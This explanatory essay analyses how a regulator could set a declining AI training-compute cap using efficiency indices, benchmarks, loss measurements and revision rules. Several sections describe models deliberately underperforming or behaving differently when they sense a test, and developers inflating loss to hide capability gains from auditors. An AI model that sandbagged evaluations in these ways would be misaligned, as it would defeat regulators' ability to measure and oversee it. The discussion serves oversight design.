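The method also needs correct answers to the same kind of task, since training on other tasks did not work. In the exercise, a stronger model supplied the answers. No stronger model exists to do this for the most capable model in the world, and a regulator may not want anyone to write out the answers to some dangerous tasks.

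Models could also underperform on tests without any dishonesty by the developer. In the post that Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when they are being evaluated. If models behaved differently in tests as a result, the index could be wrong without the developer knowing.

### Is loss easier to game than benchmarks?

Larsen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that never produces the letter Z. The model could still be extremely capable, but if it gives zero probability to a token that occurs, its loss on that token is −ln 0, which is infinite. One Z in the held-out text would then make its average loss infinite and rank it last among all models by that measure.

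Any auditor would notice an infinite loss, but a smaller increase could be harder to detect. In the earlier example with a floor of 1.7 and an exponent of 0.1, raising a model's loss from 1.95 to 2.0 would reduce the measured gain by a factor of 6.2. If the true gain were 27, the index would be 4.4 and the example cap would be 2.3×10^24 FLOP.

The regulator could reduce the problem by limiting how much any one token can add to the loss. If the limit were 10 and one token in a thousand contained a Z, those tokens could raise the model's average loss by at most 0.01. Even that increase would lead the regulator to understate effective compute by a factor of about 1.5 if the true loss were 1.95. The regulator would also have to recalculate the base-year loss with the same limit, which is easy if someone has kept the loss for each token.

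Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, calls loss "very Goodhartable", meaning that it would stop being a reliable measure once developers had a reason to manipulate it. Stein-Perlman thinks a developer could easily worsen a model's loss while barely harming the abilities the developer cares about. Kaplan also considers loss easy to game. Davidmanheim replied that most plausible alternatives are easier to game than a pretrained model's loss, but agreed that sabotaging loss on a particular dataset would be fairly trivial.

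Davidmanheim's argument is strongest when developers want their models to score well. A developer can raise a benchmark score by training for the test, but to lower loss on varied, unseen text it has to build a model that predicts text better in general. Under a recalibrated cap, developers want their models to score poorly, and Stein-Perlman's objection is stronger. In the example, a developer could hide a 6.2-fold gain by raising loss by less than 3%. Hiding the same gain on the ECI would require a drop of about 12 points, which would be much easier to notice.

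It may also be unclear what counts as gaming. Larsen and colleagues mention a company that starts training for something other than predicting the next token, changes its tokenizer in an odd way, or uses data that happen to worsen its loss. Any of these could have an honest purpose. Larsen and colleagues expect people to notice the worst abuses and improve the standard over time.

### How price collectors choose their samples

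A statistical office rarely has to worry that one shop will distort its price index. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) collects about 94,000 prices a month for goods and services. If all these prices had equal weight in a geometric average, a shop that reported one price at three times its true level would raise the index by about 0.001%.

The BLS also chooses the data itself rather than leaving that to the shops. It selects stores and items at random, and its collectors choose the specific products within each store, giving better-selling ones a higher chance. Its own staff collect about two-thirds of the prices by visiting stores. By contrast, OpenAI calculated its published losses itself, on text from its own codebase.

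A regulator could draw test questions at random from a large pool after a developer has handed over its final model. The developer would then have to neglect or sabotage a whole field of skill to be sure of a low score. Random drawing adds some noise, because one year's questions may be harder than another's. With 500 questions and a score near 50%, the typical sampling error is 2.2 percentage points, which changes the cap by about 15% on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1.

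Independent testing can also create a break in the series. If developers ran the base-year tests with their own tools and the regulator runs later ones with different tools, the change in set-up will look like a change in efficiency. However, a developer can keep a copy of a base-year model, and the regulator can test it again years later under the new conditions. Price statisticians don't have this option, because they can't go back to 1996 to buy a basket of groceries.

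### Secret questions and rotating questions

Secret questions protect comparability best, because the regulator can reuse them for years. Lifland and colleagues would include some private benchmarks in the ECI to make it harder to game, and would let outside organisations test companies' internal models. But a developer that runs the model on its own computers can record every question the model receives, so the regulator would need to run the tests on machines that the developer can't monitor. Outsiders also can't check whether secret questions are fair, and a single leak can end the series of comparable scores.

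Rotating tests limits the damage from leaks but requires new links in the index, which risk chain drift. The history of SWE-bench shows how often rotation might be necessary. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that scores on the new test's public section rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI has since re-examined that test too.

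A regulator who replaced the whole test every eight months would have to link a new test to the old one four times in three years. If each link had an independent error of 1.5 ECI points, these errors alone would typically make the cap wrong by a factor of about 1.6. Replacing a quarter of the questions each year would leave the rest to link one year's test to the next, but it would expose each question for longer.

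Schaeffer and colleagues' results suggest that the regulator could also keep the problems but change their wording or numbers. A much higher score on the original versions than on the altered ones would indicate memorisation. The changes could make a problem slightly easier or harder, so the regulator should also test both versions on a stored model that has seen neither.

### A shared text for measuring loss

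A loss-based index could use a shared held-out dataset, which Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could make fairly easily. This would stop each company from choosing its own text, but the text would have to stay secret, because a single copy in the training data badly distorted loss in the MATH experiments.

Replacing the text introduces a different error. A newer model has read more recent material, so it may predict a recent document better only because it recognises the names and events. If this lowered its loss from 2.0 to 1.99 in the example with a floor of 1.7, the index would be about 40% too high and the cap about 29% too low. Unpublished documents written before the base year would avoid the problem, but they are in limited supply and would cover no new subjects.

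### Auditors who try to draw out full ability

Keeping tests secret and rotating them does little against a model that underperforms on every version. Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data to look for manipulation, and give the model extra training to bring out abilities the company had hidden. For example, a model that avoids the letter Z might start using it after a short period of training on ordinary text.

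The regulator would have to give the base-year model the same extra training as the new model. Suppose this training adds 3 ECI points to the score of a model whose abilities were not hidden. If auditors train only the new model, the index counts those points as better methods, and the example cap falls to 2.3×10^23 FLOP instead of 3.7×10^23. Training both models removes the error if both gain the same number of points. Auditors would also have to apply each new technique for drawing out abilities to the stored base-year model.

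## Revising estimates after training runs are approved

Retesting a stored base-year model can change an efficiency estimate that a regulator has already used to approve training runs. Statisticians call each published version of an estimate a vintage. A regulator needs rules for what happens to an approved run or a finished model when a later vintage implies a different cap.

### Why estimates change

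The simplest reason to revise an estimate is new data. A developer may disclose a model's training compute long after release, or researchers may discover that a model trained with less compute had already reached the base-year score.

New methods can change an estimate even when the data stay the same. In 2026 Epoch AI rebuilt its capabilities index as a Bayesian model. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) reports that this gives better-justified uncertainty estimates. The same year, METR corrected a mistake in its time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve of success rate against task length, and until March 2026 the fitting procedure made these curves slightly too shallow. According to METR (2026), this tended to lower the horizons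 of weak models and raise those of strong ones. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

A similar correction to an efficiency index would change the cap. If the year-three estimate fell by 20% and the base-year figure stayed the same, A would drop from 27 to 21.6 and the example cap would rise from 3.7×10^23 to 4.6×10^23 FLOP.

Scores can also shift when researchers re-estimate the scale. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164 on Epoch's index, while Mantell and Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives it 166. At 6.5 points per 2.7-fold increase in compute, two points correspond to a factor of 1.36 in compute. If the base-year score stayed the same, the example cap would fall to 2.7×10^23 FLOP. The scores of the two anchor models could change too, since Epoch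 AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes keeping them at 130 and 150 as only a rough plan.

Estimates for the newest and most capable models matter most for a cap, and they are also the most likely to change. METR's tests have few tasks long enough to challenge such models, so the results depend heavily on how researchers analyse them. After correcting the fitting mistake, METR put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success raised the model's success rate but lowered the estimate to 9 hours, because it made the fitted curve steeper. Leaving out the publicly available tasks instead lowered the 12-hour estimate to about 7 hours.

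### Revisions to US price indices

According to the reference page *U.S. Consumer Price Index*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics never revises its main consumer price index, the version without seasonal adjustment, after publication. It revises the seasonally adjusted version each February. The unadjusted figures stay fixed because the government uses them to raise Social Security benefits and, according to Treasury's *What is the semiannual inflation rate?*, to set the inflation part of the interest on savings bonds. If the figures could change later, the government would have to reopen payments it had already made.

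US tax brackets once followed the same index, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Chained Consumer Price Index* (2006) describes. Since 2017 they have followed the chained index, which accounts for shoppers switching between kinds of goods. To calculate it, statisticians need monthly data on what households bought, and these arrive late. They therefore publish an initial estimate, revise it three times and issue a final figure 10 to 12 months after the first. Revisions to the 12-month change have generally been 0.2 percentage points or less, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Frequently Asked Questions about the Chained Consumer Price Index*.

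The tax system uses index figures before they are final. The Congressional Budget Office noted that indexing taxes to the chained index would mean using initial and interim values, which typically contain errors. These errors would not accumulate if each year's adjustment were calculated from an earlier base year.

The same precaution would help with a cap. Suppose the regulator estimates a fivefold efficiency gain in the first year and later learns that it was threefold. The gains in years two and three are also threefold, and the regulator measures them correctly. If it divides the previous year's cap by the latest gain, the index in year three is 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 and the cap is 2.2×10^23 FLOP. If it recalculates from the original 10^25 FLOP using the corrected figures, the index is 27 and the cap is 3.7×10^23 FLOP. The first-year mistake then affects only the runs the regulator approved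 or refused before the correction.

Preliminary figures can be poor when behaviour changes suddenly. The Tax Policy Center's *How the Pandemic Affected the TCJA’s Shift to A Chained CPI Index* notes that early values of the chained index rely on older spending data, and that the resulting projections were probably not very good during the pandemic. Early efficiency estimates would be similarly doubtful after a new training method changed how performance relates to compute.

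Revisions to efficiency estimates could also be far larger than revisions to inflation estimates. An error of 0.2 percentage points in inflation moves a $50,000 tax threshold by $100. Gundlach and colleagues roughly halved their estimate of total progress from one version of their paper to the next.

### Judging decisions by the data available at the time

The economist Athanasios Orphanides showed how much revisions can matter for a policy that follows a formula. Orphanides (2001), in *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data*, studied the Taylor rule, which recommends an interest rate for a central bank. With everything in per cent, the usual version is:

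interest rate = 2 + inflation + ½ × (inflation − 2) + ½ × output gap

The output gap is the difference between what an economy produces and what it could produce without pushing up inflation. Suppose inflation is 4% and statisticians first estimate the gap at −3%. The rule then gives an interest rate of 5.5%. If they later revise the gap to +1%, the rule gives 7.5% for the same date.

Orphanides found that the recommendations the rule would have given at the time differ considerably from those based on revised data. In an earlier version of the paper, Orphanides (1998), he also reported that the recommendations were still changing substantially a year after the quarter they applied to.

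Revised data can also make past officials look worse than they were. One explanation for the high US inflation of the 1970s is that the Federal Reserve responded too weakly to expected inflation before Paul Volcker became its chairman in 1979. In *Monetary Policy Rules, Macroeconomic Stability and Inflation*, Orphanides (2001) used the information officials had at the time and found that the Federal Reserve responded strongly to inflation forecasts both before and after 1979. If so, weak responses to forecasts do not explain the inflation.

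If a regulator approves a training run that later turns out to be too large, stored vintages of the estimates can show whether the regulator misapplied the rule or applied it correctly to a bad estimate. Misapplying the rule calls for better enforcement, while a bad estimate calls for better measurement or a wider margin. The record would need to include the data and code as well as the published index, so that others could repeat the calculation. Anyone testing a proposed rule on past years should use the same record, because a rule that looks safe with revised figures might have approved dangerous runs with the figures available at the time.

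### Revising the example cap up or down

Suppose the regulator estimates in year three that efficiency has tripled each year, sets the cap at 3.7×10^23 FLOP and approves a run of exactly that size. The table shows what a later estimate would imply.

| Later estimate of the annual gain | Correct cap for year three (FLOP) | Base-year compute needed to match the approved run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.25×10^24 | 3×10^24 |
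| 3-fold | 3.7×10^23 | 10^25 |
| 5-fold | 8×10^22 | 4.6×10^25 |

If the gain was fivefold, the approved run was 4.6 times over the correct cap. If it was twofold, the regulator wrongly refused every run between 3.7×10^23 and 1.25×10^24 FLOP.

A developer can make up for much of a wrongful refusal later. If efficiency doubles again by year four, a developer that was refused a run of 10^24 FLOP can reach the same performance with 5×10^23 FLOP, which is under that year's corrected cap of 6.25×10^23. The developer still loses a year, which could ruin a small company or delay a useful product.

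An overly generous approval of a training run is harder to undo than an overpaid benefit. If a government pays a pensioner $20 a month too much, it can deduct the excess from later payments or write it off, and it loses at most the amount overpaid. A trained model keeps its abilities after the regulator corrects the index, and its developer can still copy it, sell access to it or use it to train other models. If the developer has published the model's weights (the trained parameters), nobody can recall every copy.

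Once the model exists, the regulator can test it directly against the base-year result. This matters most when the index tracks the leading laboratory's efficiency. If an ordinary developer with only an eightfold efficiency gain carried out the approved run, its model would still be well within the original limit, even if the leader's efficiency had risen 125-fold. After revising an estimate, the regulator should therefore test the model again before imposing penalties.

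### Rules for runs already approved

The regulator could apply revisions only to future runs, make approvals provisional, set the cap below the estimate to leave a margin for error, or restrict how developers use finished models. These rules differ in who bears the consequences of a mistake.

| Rule | Who bears the cost if efficiency was underestimated | Who bears the cost if efficiency was overestimated |
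|---|---|---|
| Revisions apply only to future runs | The public | Developers whose runs the regulator refused |
| Provisional approval | Mainly the developer that carried out the run | Developers whose runs the regulator refused |
| Safety margin | All developers up to the size of the margin, the public beyond it | All developers, who also lose the margin |
| Conditions on use | The developer through lost sales, the public through any remaining risk | Developers whose runs the regulator refused |

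The regulator could apply revised estimates only to future runs. This is closest to how the main consumer price index is treated, and it lets developers plan. But developers know their own methods better than the regulator does. If they expected the regulator to raise its estimate of efficiency, they would hurry to get runs approved first. The regulator could limit this by letting approvals expire if training has not started within, say, two months. It would still have to accept every oversized model trained under the old estimate.

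Under provisional approval, a developer may start a run but has to comply with later estimates. In the example, a run planned for 100 days at a steady pace would exceed the revised cap on day 22. If the developer then had to stop, it would have a partly trained model that was probably weaker than one designed for 8×10^22 FLOP from the start. If the revision came after training, the developer might have to withhold the model from use or delete it.

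Investors would be reluctant to pay for a run on those terms. The developer would also strongly want to keep the final estimate low, which would give it another reason to hide its efficiency. If the final estimate took as long as the final chained price index, most models would already be in use when it arrived. A regulator that made developers wait for it would delay every release by about a year.

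**Safety margin.** The regulator could use its own record of revisions to decide how far below the estimate to set the cap. For each past estimate, it would divide the final efficiency index by the first published one. If nine out of ten of these ratios were no higher than m, the cap would be

T(t) = T(0) / (m × first estimate of A)

If m were 1.5, the example cap would be 2.5×10^23 FLOP instead of 3.7×10^23. This margin would restrict developers every year, including years when the first estimate was right. It would also be too small for the revision in the example, because a run at the lower cap would still be 3.1 times over the correct limit.

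A new index has no record of revisions, so at first the regulator would have to base the margin on statistical intervals. These are so wide that a cautious margin would greatly lower the cap. To cover the tenfold annual gain at the top of the interval that Ho and colleagues gave for the first LLaMA family, the regulator would need a margin of 37, which would lower the cap to 10^22 FLOP.

The regulator could leave the training approval in place but restrict what the developer does with the model. It might forbid publishing the weights, require monitoring of customers, or bar the developer from using the model to build its successor. It can relax these restrictions if later tests show the model is within the original limit. The restrictions offer less protection against theft, or against a model that is dangerous while still inside the company.

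No single rule covers both the training run and the later use of the model. A reasonable combination would let approved runs finish, give the cap a modest margin and require new tests whenever the index rises by more than that margin. Developers would have to wait for the final estimate only if they wanted to publish the weights, because publication cannot be reversed. Models that developers use internally would still pose some risk to the public.

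### Levels and growth rates in METR's time horizons

A November 2026 reanalysis of METR's time horizons suggests that revisions can change a measure's level much more than its growth rate. METR bases each task's length on how long people took to complete it, or on an estimate when it has no usable times. The headline calculation treats these lengths as exact, but METR's own analysis suggests that only about 80% of individual attempt times are within a factor of three of the true length.

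*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates how uncertainty in the human completion times affects the results. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the models' horizons by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28–47%. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

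The growth rate is more stable because an error that affects every model equally cancels out. If all the horizons are 2.3 times too long, the ratio between any two is still correct. The failed attempts did not affect all models equally, but even the largest difference, between 28% and 47%, changes the ratio of two horizons by only 15%.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that the estimated length of a time horizon depends on the method. They fitted data on 228 tasks and 26 models, allowing a task's difficulty for AI to rise unevenly with the time people take to complete it. Some of their estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. They did not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

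Researchers found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Horizons can thus grow at a steady rate while ability grows unevenly.

Growth rates also depend on how researchers define the time horizon. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines it as the length of the longest task at which a model is more reliable than people. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's usual measure over the same period. Over a year, a horizon would grow 80-fold at the first rate and 3.4-fold at the second.

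One possible bias could change even the growth rate of the usual measure. METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make the recorded times for hard tasks too short compared with those for easy ones. The true horizons would then have grown faster than METR's figures indicate. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

### Should a cap depend on growth rates?

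An efficiency index is a ratio, so it already has the same protection against errors that affect every model equally, but a rule based on a level lacks that protection. If a regulator banned models with horizons above 8 hours and horizons were mismeasured by a factor of 2.3, the true limit would be 3.5 or 18 hours.

The regulator could go further and lower the cap at a fixed annual rate, r, without measuring efficiency each year:

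T(t) = T(0) / r^t

Developers would know the cap years ahead, and a noisy new model could not change it. A small error in the assumed rate of efficiency growth would also do little harm at first. If efficiency triples each year, it doubles about every 7.6 months, and the cap in year three would be 3.7×10^23 FLOP. If the true doubling time were 10% shorter or longer, the correct cap that year would be 2.6×10^23 or 5.0×10^23 FLOP. But the error would grow each year. With a doubling time 10% shorter than assumed, the cap would be 2.3 times too high after about seven years, as far off as a one-time 2.3-fold error in the index would make it.

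The stability of METR's growth rate is also weak evidence that a regulator could choose r accurately. Horizons grow because of larger training runs as well as better methods, so their growth rate is not an efficiency rate. The annual efficiency rate is the main point of dispute, with published estimates from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold. Even if estimates of past rates agreed well, the future rate would remain uncertain. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable statistical models to METR's data equally well, but their forecasts differ greatly.

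A fixed rate would therefore work best as a temporary rule between measurements. The cap would fall on schedule, and every year or two the regulator would compare current methods directly with the base-year result and recalculate the cap from the original limit. If efficiency gains sped up, as METR believes they did at Anthropic, the cap would fall too slowly until the next comparison, so the regulator would also need the power to make that comparison early.
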